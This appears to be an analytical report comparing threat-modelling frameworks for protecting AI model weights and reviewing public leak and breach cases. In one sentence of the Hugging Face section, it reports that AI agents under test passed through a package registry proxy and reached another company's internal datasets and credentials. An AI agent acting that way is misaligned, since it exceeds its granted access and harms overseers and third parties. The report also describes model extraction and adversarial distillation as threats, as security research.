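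The guidance consists of questions for a security review and a list of 11 threats. Many of the questions are about training data, because Marshall and colleagues considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or misleading examples in the training data to change how the model behaves. One question is about theft: "What is the impact of your model being copied/stolen?"

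For each threat, they name the closest parallels in traditional security. Poisoning a particular part of the data is like planting malicious software on a company's network, and a store of shared models with a poisoned model in it is like an app store hosting undetected malware. These parallels help the case for STRIDE because an engineer can start from something familiar.

The parallel was less clear for "model stealing", which in this guidance means imitating a model by querying it. Marshall and colleagues suggested a kind of read-only tampering, or perhaps information disclosure, and ended the entry with a question mark. Their defences are to return less detail with each answer, round off the confidence scores and reject badly formed queries. None of these would stop someone from copying stored weights. They rated the threat "important" for models used in security and "moderate" otherwise,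 below the "critical" rating they gave targeted poisoning. These ratings date from a time when spam filters and image classifiers were typical examples, so they are of little use for judging the threat to a frontier model today.

Threat 11, the most useful one here, covers ordinary flaws in the software that a machine learning system depends on. Marshall and colleagues wrote that attacking this software was still easier than attacking the learning process. If so, a threat model that covered only the new attacks would omit the easiest way in.

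#### How STRIDE-AI changes the six properties

Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, redefined the properties behind the six STRIDE categories. Their method, STRIDE-AI, starts from the assets worth protecting rather than from a diagram of the software. The team lists what each asset should do and how it could fail, using a technique that engineers developed for military equipment and later used in aircraft and cars. The team then matches each failure to a security property and to the STRIDE threat that violates it.

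| Threat | Property | Meaning in STRIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Someone can verify that an output came from the model |
| Tampering | Integrity | Outsiders cannot change or add to information at any point in the model's life |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Using the model reveals nothing except the input and the output |
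| Denial of service | Availability | The model gives useful outputs that are clearly different from random noise |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Only authorised people can submit inputs and receive the outputs |

Some of these definitions are quite different from the usual ones. Ordinary STRIDE treats a service as available if people can reach it and it works, but STRIDE-AI treats a model as unavailable if it responds promptly with nonsense. Someone who fills the training data with random examples can therefore cause a denial of service without attacking the server.

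Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality for training data more exactly. Suppose a team trains a model *F* on a dataset *f*, which contains a record *e*. The team then replaces *e* with a random record *r* and trains a second model, *F′*, on the new dataset, *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}. The dataset is confidential if someone who observes *F* in use can learn no more about *e* than someone who observes *F′*. Including a person's record in the data should therefore not help an observer find out what it contains.

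Their worked example is a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants run by Light-source, a European energy company. Sensors at the plants send readings to a small device that signs them. Light-source's platform collects the readings, labels those meant for training, and streams them to TOREADOR, a separate platform from an EU research project. TOREADOR trains the model and sends back predictions, which help staff maintain parts before they break.

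Mauri and Damiani looked closely at two assets. The first, the stream of training data, needs authenticity and integrity, so the threats are spoofing and tampering. In a spoofing attack, someone would pose as one platform to the other, which they note would be easier if Light-source's users logged in with only a password. They describe this as a standard problem for systems spread over several platforms, and this part of their analysis could have come from the container study.

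The tampering threat is more specific to machine learning. An attacker might add false readings or change the labels on real ones. The signatures rule out false readings but do not protect the labels, which Light-source adds after the device has signed the data. Signed container images are similarly vulnerable to tampering during the build.

The second asset, the trained model, needs integrity and availability. Mauri and Damiani give the example of an attacker with remote access who slows the model until its predictions arrive too late to be useful. They call this tampering, although the harm is a loss of availability. They scored the threats out of 10 on five measures, such as potential damage and ease of attack. They rated model tampering (an average of 5.2), data tampering (4.4) and data spoofing (4.0) as medium risks, but acknowledge that such scores are subjective.

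They do not consider whether someone might copy the trained model. This may be reasonable for a solar plant, but the omission comes partly from the method. Five of the six definitions are about a model in use, and the sixth, integrity, is about changes. Copying a file of weights from a store violates none of these definitions if they are taken literally.

Mauri and Damiani's list of assets only partly fixes this. It includes "model parameters", such as a neural network's weights, which they say should be confidential, and the attack they cite is extraction through queries. But it also includes "trained models", for which they require only integrity and availability. An analyst who labels a checkpoint a "trained model" rather than "model parameters" may therefore not consider disclosure.

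*ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks on AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a separate framework from Mauri and Damiani's of the same name, extends tampering to include the contamination of training data. It also treats elevation of privilege as jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse, instead of gaining administrator rights on a machine. This makes the category less useful for analysing weight theft, because an intruder with administrator rights on a training cluster may be able to copy the weights, whereas a user who jailbreaks a chatbot normally gets only its answers. The new meanings are useful additions, but a team that replaces the old ones with them could miss the threats that matter most for theft.

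#### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems drawn from real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. ATLAS groups attacks by the attacker's goal, whereas STRIDE groups threats by the security property lost, so a team can use ATLAS to check for anything its STRIDE analysis may have missed.

Unlike STRIDE-AI, ATLAS clearly covers the theft of a stored model. MITRE's *Exfiltration* describes attackers who try to steal AI artifacts, either for their value as intellectual property or for use in later attacks. ATLAS has separate entries for taking files by ordinary hacking and for extracting information through a model's query interface (*Exfiltration via AI Inference API*). Sophos's table and Microsoft's list of threats omit this distinction. The distinction matters because rounding off a model's answers may hinder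 extraction but does not protect a checkpoint store. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* adds that someone with a complete copy can prepare further attacks offline, where the owner will have trouble detecting them.

ATLAS's main defence for stored models is access control. According to PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue, this one measure is meant to help against finding, collecting, stealing and tampering with models. The defence against theft is therefore largely the same as for any other file, even in a catalogue written specifically for AI. The Coalition for Secure AI criticises ATLAS and similar frameworks for concentrating on deployed models and neglecting problems that arise during development.

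ATLAS also links container registries directly to AI models. PromptRiskDB records an exercise, dated September 2023, in which Trend Micro researchers found more than 8,000 private container registries accidentally exposed to the internet. About 70% of them also let outsiders change the contents. ATLAS lists the exercise as an example of tampering with AI models through the supply chain, so it is evidence about integrity rather than theft. The survey also covered exposed registries in general, not those of frontier developers specifically.

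## The case for starting from the weights and the attacker

A security team can also start with the asset it most needs to protect, work out who would want to steal it and what they are capable of, and then choose defences that would stop them. RAND took this approach in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its 2024 study of theft from frontier developers.

RAND focused on protecting the weights because they are the product of nearly everything expensive about a model: computing power, training data and improvements in method. A rival would otherwise have to acquire all of these, but a thief who has the weights needs only processors and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated that running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

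Weights are also easier to guard than some other secrets. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, but most work with a model doesn't require free access to the whole weight file. A company can therefore give staff an interface that runs the model but makes the weights hard to copy. This helps against a thief who has logged in with a valid credential. Most of the defences in Wong and colleagues' container study would not slow such a thief down.

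### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With their help, it sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each class can do everything the weaker classes can. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the matching class of attacker.

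| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access control, access logs, multifactor login, basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy on the company's network, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying harder, approval by several people, a program against insider threats |
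| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, protection of weights while in use, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, security on a par with top-secret government systems |

Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it. From SL3 upwards, RAND asks for independent layers of security, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. It asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

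The threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest level. Some of the equipment did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

RAND considered five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, public access over the internet, and use on another organization's machines. The code repository is not among them, because it does not hold the weights.

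To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND listed attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. It included a vector if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said attackers had used it in cases that never became public. The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 security.

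RAND placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the relevant vector. If a vector scores 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and 3 for the fourth, the defence against it first appears at SL4. Eight vectors were out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company that plans for states has to pay for defences against those eight, which it could reasonably ignore if it planned only for criminals.

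The scores are approximate. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or verbal answers. RAND describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions, not a mathematical average. It also adjusted the levels after further discussion, for example to add the independent layers.

### Which attacks the container study covers

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. The table below shortens their names and compares them with the threats in Wong and colleagues' container study. The comparison in the right-hand column is a judgement, since the two studies sort threats differently. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not discovered or fixed. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as electromagnetic emissions from a computer.

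| Category | Attack vectors | In the container study? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Flaws that have a patch; reported flaws without a full patch; individual zero-days; zero-days at scale | Mostly |
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering; password cracking; exposed credentials; expansion of illegitimate access | Yes |
| Undermining the access control system | Encryption or authentication flaws; intentional backdoors; code flaws; access to secret material behind a protocol | Partly: theft of signing keys |
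| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong configuration; less secure copies of data; less secure ways to gain access | Partly: default passwords and risky settings |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine learning software; compromise of its supply chain; prompt-triggered code execution; model extraction; model distillation | No |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Access to disconnected networks; side channels; eavesdropping | Partly: unencrypted transfers |
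| Unauthorized physical access | Direct access to systems; planted portable devices; access to devices elsewhere; evasion of entry controls; penetration of protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover | No |
| Supply chain attacks | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors with access to information | Partly: altered code and images |
| Human intelligence | Bribes; extortion; placement of job candidates; leverage over the organization; access that the organization approved | No |

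The container study is strongest on stolen credentials and flawed software. It does not cover AI-specific attacks, physical access or human intelligence, which together make up 17 of the 38 vectors. The share of vectors it omits does not measure the danger, because some vectors are far more common than others and each counts equally, whether it is a military takeover or an exposed password.

The reason for the gap matters more than the number. Wong and colleagues' diagram included no building and no employee who could be bribed. It showed the developer as an outside party, and STRIDE per element covers only spoofing and repudiation for outside parties. The method therefore wouldn't lead an analyst to ask about disclosure by a developer who copies a file for money, though a careful analyst might still think of it when looking at the store.

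RAND's additions also rest on weaker evidence than the rest of its list. The experts largely agreed about attacks on software, credentials and access controls, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and nontrivial access to data or networks. Most agreed that nobody could be very sure about AI-specific attacks. But they agreed that insiders were a significant risk and deserved a lot of effort.

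RAND offers a reason for the thin evidence. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A survey of known incidents, such as the container study, would therefore underestimate what states do. This is plausible, but readers cannot check it, and the same argument could defend almost any claim about secret abilities.

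### How a complete list can mislead

The argument against relying on STRIDE alone starts with its categories, which name kinds of harm and do not rank attackers. If someone could copy a checkpoint, the team writes down "information disclosure" whether the thief would be a hobbyist or an intelligence agency, so the team cannot tell from the entry how strong the defence has to be.

The argument's next assumption is that states want frontier weights. RAND gives several signs of states' capacity, including the 231 cyber operations that American spy agencies carried out in 2011 and estimates that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on such operations. But these figures do not show that any state has tried to steal weights. The case that states want them is mostly an inference from how much the weights are worth and how cheaply a thief could use them.

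At least one developer has reasoned from the asset and the attacker, much as RAND recommends. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic made security its main priority that April partly because its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers.

RAND points out that a state with existing tools and staff can also use the same flaw in a popular program for many operations, so each further attack costs it much less. An analyst who considers only the cost of finding a new flaw might therefore wrongly conclude that few attackers would bother.

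The case also depends on the premise that a defence can stop a weak attacker but fail against a strong one. RAND adds that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent patching does not protect against an administrator who takes a bribe.

If all this is right, a team can answer every STRIDE question and still spend its money in the wrong places. Much of the stage-by-category table in the previous section consists of access control, encryption, logs and backups, all of which RAND expects at SL1. A company could put all of these in place at every stage and still be protected mainly against amateurs. A full list is therefore poor evidence that the weights are safe from a state, though this doesn't make the list wrong or useless.

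#### Replies from the side of STRIDE

STRIDE's users can reply that the list is meant for finding threats, which a team ranks afterwards. Microsoft's 2019 guidance on machine learning gave each threat a severity rating, and Mauri and Damiani scored theirs out of ten. Shostack acknowledged in 2008 that threat modelling can also start from assets or attackers. On this view, STRIDE leaves out attackers because ranking is a separate step.

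This answers the complaint about ranking well, but it leaves two problems. A ranking only orders the threats already listed, so it doesn't help with a bribe or a break-in that was left out. A team can fix this by including staff and buildings in its diagram, although Kohnfelder and Garg placed physical security and rogue administrators beyond STRIDE's basic threats.

The other problem is that a single score can't show how the difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker. Mauri and Damiani's measures include ease of attack, but an attack that is too hard for a hobbyist may be routine for an intelligence agency. RAND avoids this problem by scoring each attack vector separately for each class of attacker. A team using STRIDE could do the same with its own list of threats, which would give it most of what RAND's method offers for software.

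STRIDE's users can also point out that RAND drew on NIST's general framework for cybersecurity and on two MITRE catalogues, ATLAS and its older counterpart for ordinary computer systems, ATT&CK. RAND expects most security experts to recognise a majority of its vectors. Its measures include NIST's standard for secure software development at SL2 and, at SL4, the third level of SLSA, a supply-chain scheme that Google published.

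RAND chose not to organise its list by any of these frameworks, partly to focus on theft and partly to spare readers outside the field extra terminology. So the two approaches share many defences and differ mainly in how they select and order them. RAND generally advises companies to put mature versions of one level's measures in place before investing in the next, so a company worried about spies still needs the passwords and patches that the container study covers.

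RAND's method is incomplete too, because it covers only theft. A company that followed it exactly could neglect attackers who alter a checkpoint or shut down the serving machines, while using STRIDE would lead it to consider both. RAND also warns that a framework with very specific requirements may draw attention away from what a particular organization needs, so a checklist of security levels can mislead a team in much the same way as a list of STRIDE threats.

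#### How complete STRIDE lists are in practice

The argument so far has made the generous assumption that a team's STRIDE list is complete. *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) had 57 final-year master's students in computer science apply STRIDE, and measured how many valid threats they found per hour, how many of their entries were wrong and how many threats they overlooked.

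The students made relatively few false entries but missed many real threats. They were not experienced engineers, so a professional team might do better, but the result suggests that a STRIDE list is more likely to omit real threats than to include false ones. Omissions are the more serious error for a company guarding weights, because a false entry wastes some time, whereas a missed route may lead an attacker to the weights.

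This doesn't prove that RAND's list is better. RAND tested its list by asking experts to comment on it, and no comparable experiment appears to have measured how many threats a team would miss when using it. A ready-made list saves each team from thinking of every attack vector itself, but RAND says that its list is not exhaustive and that unknown methods of attack probably exist.

### Protecting the ideas behind the model

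The choice of what to protect changes the threat model. For example, a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applied the same approach to the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Drawing on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts, it identified 44 attack vectors and set out a separate set of five security levels.

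These insights are worth a lot. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model straight away, without doing any research. Using a stolen insight still takes data, processors and skilled engineers, but the thief can apply it to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had learned of this technique before it was published could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

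Insights are also harder to contain than weights, since some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in a conversation. The experts considered careless talk and other human weaknesses highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Ranking attackers is therefore less useful for protecting insights, since even the weakest may benefit from an overheard remark.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore emphasize compartmentalization most, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. At the higher levels, this makes ordinary work harder. Companies might need shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

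The report also affects how to read the container study's findings on code repository leaks, because a frontier developer's repository contains some of its most valuable insights. Blocking uploads that contain a recognisable key does not protect a new training method, which, unlike a key, the company cannot revoke after a leak.

A company can protect the two assets to different levels. It might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. But it can't protect the insights while neglecting the weights, because someone who obtains the weights may learn some of the methods used to create them.

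### How well protected the leading developers are

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report. An earlier essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, had also put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

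Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". RAND defines SL3 as the level that stops crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, so a company that falls short of it may be vulnerable to some of them as well as to states. News accounts of the reviews, by contrast, suggested that both companies could keep out criminals but not states.

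According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable because outsiders can't easily see how many employees can open the weights or whether two layers of security are independent. But outsiders could miss weaknesses as well as strengths, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain without showing that it is too low.

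The scale itself adds to the uncertainty. RAND wrote in 2024 that its levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that judging whether a real system met them was difficult and even controversial. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, differed on some details of SL3, and disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

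Anthropic's statements support the main point about states. According to Faisal, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-day attacks, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard, and that Anthropic was investing heavily to meet it.

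This concession is stronger evidence than the leaked ratings, because it comes from people with full access and a commercial reason to sound reassuring. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic meets SL3. RAND includes insiders among the attackers SL3 should stop, but a "sophisticated" insider may be more capable than the disgruntled employee RAND had in mind. A commentary on the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also notes that the company's offline monitoring, which checks activity after the fact, did not yet cover all employees or all usage on sensitive computing clusters.

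The company has tried to close some of the gaps. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that its exposure had been growing faster than its defences, because of Mythos, its heavy internal use of AI agents and the pace at which it was adding infrastructure. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had paused most new product features. Among other changes, it:

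- reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data;
- set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default;
- required internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate.

A STRIDE analysis could have produced any of these measures. The identity checks, for example, are a standard defence against spoofing. The attacker's perspective added the decision to put security ahead of other work, including research. Anthropic did not say which RAND level it reached with the changes.

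Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that, according to Rosen, further improvement would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. These steps will be expensive and could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies, which would help with the part of the analysis they are least able to do alone. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

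Outside auditors may be able to give a clearer answer. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. The commitments implement a voluntary White House accord from September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start before they have an agreed standard to apply. It is also unclear whether they will examine how the companies protect their weights.

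## Do thieves reach weights through registries and stolen credentials?

Wong and colleagues' container study leads an analyst to expect a thief who logs in to a store with someone else's credential. RAND expects that thief too, along with employees who copy files for a competitor, partners who already hold a copy, and rivals who learn from a model's answers. A break-in with a stolen password therefore fits both accounts equally well, and only cases in which nobody needed to steal a password can distinguish them.

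The table covers eight public cases. The people who reported them did not use STRIDE, so the entries in that column are judgements.

| Case | What got out | Kind of access | STRIDE category | Were weights involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face tokens (2023) | Working access tokens | Tokens left in public files | Information disclosure, with spoofing possible | Some tokens opened private models, but nobody has reported a theft |
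| Hugging Face Spaces (2024) | Keys belonging to users' applications | Unauthorized, method unpublished | Information disclosure | None reported |
| Hugging Face intrusion (July 2026) | Internal datasets and service credentials | AI agents that had passed through a package registry proxy | Information disclosure and spoofing | None reported |
| Fireworks AI (October 2026) | Billing data, secrets, datasets, incomplete models | Misused internal credentials and a breached cloud supplier | Spoofing and information disclosure | Yes, some customers' incomplete models |
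| LLaMA (2023) | A full set of weights | Permitted research access | Information disclosure | Yes |
| Mistral (2024) | A compressed copy of an older model | A customer's permitted access | Information disclosure | Yes |
| Linwei Ding (2022–2023) | Google's designs for AI chips and data centres | His own employee account | Information disclosure | No |
| Distillation (since at least late 2024) | Capabilities, by way of answers | Queries, some from disguised customers | Spoofing in part, otherwise a poor fit | No |

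### Exposed tokens and the Hugging Face breaches

Hugging Face is the closest thing in AI to Docker Hub, and a company can keep some of the models it stores there private.

In late 2023, researchers at the security company Lasso searched public files on Hugging Face and GitHub and found 1,681 Hugging Face tokens that still worked. The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Several hundred of the tokens gave write access as well as read access. The container study found a similar pattern with container images.

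Most of the alarm was about tampering. Meta was already giving away the best-known models within reach, such as Llama 2, so copying them would have done the company little harm. The tokens also gave access to private models, which are the ones that matter for theft. But it was researchers who found the tokens, and nobody has publicly reported that a thief used them first.

The security company Wiz later found leaked secrets on GitHub from many companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. Wiz warned that these secrets could expose private models, according to OffSeq's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*. OffSeq's own summary also counts private models among the leaked items, which confuses the secrets with the models they might give access to.

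The 2024 breach was at Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where users run small AI applications. It put at risk the keys those applications use to log in to other services. Hugging Face revoked tokens and emailed the affected users but did not disclose their number or the type of attack, according to BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets*. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the keys would have opened a store of private weights.

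In its repairs, Hugging Face abolished tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, so that it could trace actions more easily. In STRIDE's terms, a shared token is a repudiation problem, because a log that lists only the organisation does not show which employee downloaded a model. The company also planned to replace its broad read and write tokens with narrower ones, which matches the container study's advice about least privilege.

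In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI passed through a package registry proxy and then accessed internal datasets and service credentials at Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026). A package registry proxy is a program that fetches software packages from registries and keeps copies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. This is the only one of the eight cases in which the intruder is known to have passed through registry software. In the 2023 case, the store's only role was that people had left keys in it.

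All three cases support the first step of the registry analysis, in which a store exposes credentials. There are no public reports that anyone in these cases took the second step of using a credential to fetch private weights.

### Fireworks AI and the search for a confirmed theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, states that there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It mentions theft and leakage separately, so the LLaMA and Mistral cases probably do not contradict this statement. The report also notes that intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, such as by accessing Microsoft's email systems.

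One later case that comes close is the breach of Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. On October 6, 2026, the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. On October 24, intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted those machines. On November 9, the company confirmed that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

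Two Chinese-language reports describe the incomplete models as model weights. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) adds that Fireworks' first notice reported no unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets, so the company's account of what it had lost changed considerably in about a month.

It is less clear which of the two breaches reached the models. Claims Journal's story, from Bloomberg, links the models to the misused credentials. If that is right, Fireworks is the best public example of the route the container study describes, in which a credential leads to weights. But *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists billing information and secrets under the first breach and seems to place "datasets and other AI-related data" under the second. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) likewise describes the first breach as access to keys that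 a few customers had stored for evaluation jobs, and the second as the cause of the wider loss. On that reading, the thieves reached the weights through a supplier, a route the container study only partly covers.

It is also unclear how serious the loss was. An intruder who had access to a file may not have copied it. "Incomplete" could mean half-trained models or parts of finished ones. None of these reports names a frontier developer among the owners, and some customers use Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The intruders may have obtained adapted versions of such models. On the public evidence, the December 2025 finding still seems to hold for frontier weights a year later.

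Fireworks connected the breaches to a crime called LLMjacking, in which thieves take over a company's access to AI models and resell it. Greig cites researchers at Google who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. In several of their investigations, they found that the groups were mainly after tokens and credentials. That makes commercial sense, since a thief can sell a working account straight away, whereas a buyer of stolen weights needs a lot of processors to run them. These crimes are good evidence that credentials are a common way into AI systems, but not that thieves use them to reach weights, because most of these criminals seem to want access they can resell.

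The damage also spread to Fireworks' customers. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that, according to Uber, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. The coding company Cursor said that a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, and the chain ended with a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace. Such tampering was only a possibility after the Docker Hub breach of 2019, but it happened at Cursor, so the container study was right to treat disclosure, spoofing and tampering as links in one chain.

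### People who already had access

The clearest cases of leaked weights involved no break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted them on a public message board. The source was presumably someone Meta had approved, though Meta has not publicly named anyone.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to the Hugging Face registry. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. The leak happened at the customer, and the registry only hosted the leaked copy.

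Both incidents were failures of confidentiality, which STRIDE covers under information disclosure, but it is hard to place the disclosure on the diagram. Meta's store may have worked as intended, sending files to a person on the approved list. Two-factor login would still have let that person in, and encryption in transit would still have delivered the files to them. The disclosure happened later, on a computer that Meta did not control and would probably have drawn as an outside party.

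For outside parties, an analyst using STRIDE per element considers only spoofing and repudiation. Considering spoofing doesn't help here, because the recipient was who they claimed to be. Repudiation is more relevant, because if every recipient gets an identical file, each can plausibly deny having leaked it. A watermark can make the copies distinguishable, so an analyst who took repudiation seriously might have arrived at Mistral's precaution. The watermark would not have stopped the leak, but it may discourage future leaks.

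RAND's list covers such cases more directly because it includes access the organisation itself approved. Still, neither leak is a good model for the theft of a closely guarded system. Meta was already sending LLaMA to outside researchers, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed its old model quite openly. Both companies had accepted a risk that developers avoid when they keep weights on their own servers.

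The Linwei Ding case involved an insider, a software engineer at Google. Prosecutors said that from 2022 he copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account while secretly working with two technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The evidence is stronger than in most of the other cases because a court tested it.

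The files described Google's AI chips and the hardware and software that join them into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights. They were closer to the know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied for RAND. Ding read the files through his own account, so he did not need to spoof anyone's identity to reach them. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door to make it look as though he was at work in the United States when he was in China, which would count as spoofing.

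The Ding case shows that an employee with ordinary access will sometimes carry AI secrets out of a leading company, but it leaves open whether someone in his position could have taken weights. The many engineers who work on chips need to read documents about them, whereas RAND's main advice about weights is to let staff use a model without being able to copy it.

### Copying a model through its answers

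Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines distillation as training a second model, the "student", on the outputs of a first, the "teacher", so that the student learns to replicate the teacher's knowledge and capabilities. This involves no access to the teacher's weights. Developers often distill their own models to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. Distillation becomes adversarial when a rival does it to someone else's model without permission.

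In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on a very large scale. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens of text from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The advisory also lists the American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

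The companies sent their queries through the same kinds of interface that paying customers use. Some queries went through resellers that hid who was asking, and others through subscriptions that teams of developers shared. STRIDE's spoofing category covers the hidden identities, and ordinary checks on customers' accounts are a partial defence. But spoofing describes only how the companies gained access, and a customer who distilled the model under a real name would do the same harm.

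The loss itself is harder to classify. Marshall and colleagues could not settle on a category for it in 2019, and Mauri and Damiani's definition of confidentiality makes the problem harder still. That definition allows a model to reveal the input and the output, which are all a distiller needs, so a company can lose much of what makes its model valuable without any breach of confidentiality.

How much the Chinese companies gained is uncertain. The agencies argue that distillation is at the core of the companies' development strategy and saves them considerable time and money. The number of tokens alone does not establish this. DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even several billion would be a tiny share. But a small set of good examples late in training can change a model's behaviour far more than its size suggests, and the agencies say DeepSeek particularly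 wanted to copy reasoning. The allegation that the companies made the queries is therefore easier to support than the claim about how much they benefited.

A distiller also ends up with less than a thief, who gets the original model. The distiller gets a different model, the student, and still has to pay for processors, engineers and most of the training. Even so, a company that can learn much of what it wants from a rival model's answers has less reason to risk breaking into the rival's checkpoint store.

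### Why the cases cannot settle which route matters most

Weights got out, or may have, in three of the eight cases, and in two of those the source was someone with permission to have them. Three cases are too few to show that insiders and partners matter more than stolen credentials. Even if they were a random sample of all such losses, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share due to permitted access would run from about 9% to 99%.

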